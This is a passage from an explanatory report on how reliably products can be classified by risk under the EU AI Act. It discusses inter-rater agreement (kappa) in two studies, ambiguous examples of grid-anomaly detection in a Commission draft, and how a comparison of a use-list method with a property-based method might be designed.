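*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) comes closer to measuring agreement. Two researchers and a language model classified 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, and agreed on 85% of them. Almost every use was either high-risk (58%) or low-risk (41%), so if the researchers and the model both used the classes in these proportions, they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be about 0.7, which is good but leaves many disputed cases.

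*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.69 for four raters who sorted 87 of the Act's requirements rather than systems. They agreed most about requirements for documents and least about those where they had to recognise a risk specific to AI. This is weak evidence that raters may also disagree under property schemes, which depend on the second kind of judgement. The lower end of the EU's scale is uncertain too. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a set of invented cases for testing software, notes that the choice of keywords can move a case between limited and minimal risk.

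Even the European Commission's draft is hard to apply consistently. It classes a program that detects anomalies in power grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. It also describes a program that detects anomalies in the same kind of data for a human operator to check, but classes this one as not high-risk because it has no direct safety function. Two careful officials could easily disagree about a real product that resembled both.

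Measuring how often the two methods agree and how much staff time each takes would be fairly simple. Two teams of officials could classify the same 200 products, one team with each method, and record their hours. Measuring how well each method predicts serious incidents would take much longer. If 5% of products caused a serious incident within three years, that would be only about ten of the 200. Suppose officials used each method to select 50 products for scrutiny, and the use list's selection included five of the ten while the property scheme's included seven. Chance could easily explain the difference. With 2,000 products and 500 selections per method, a result of 50 against 70 would be much harder to attribute to chance.
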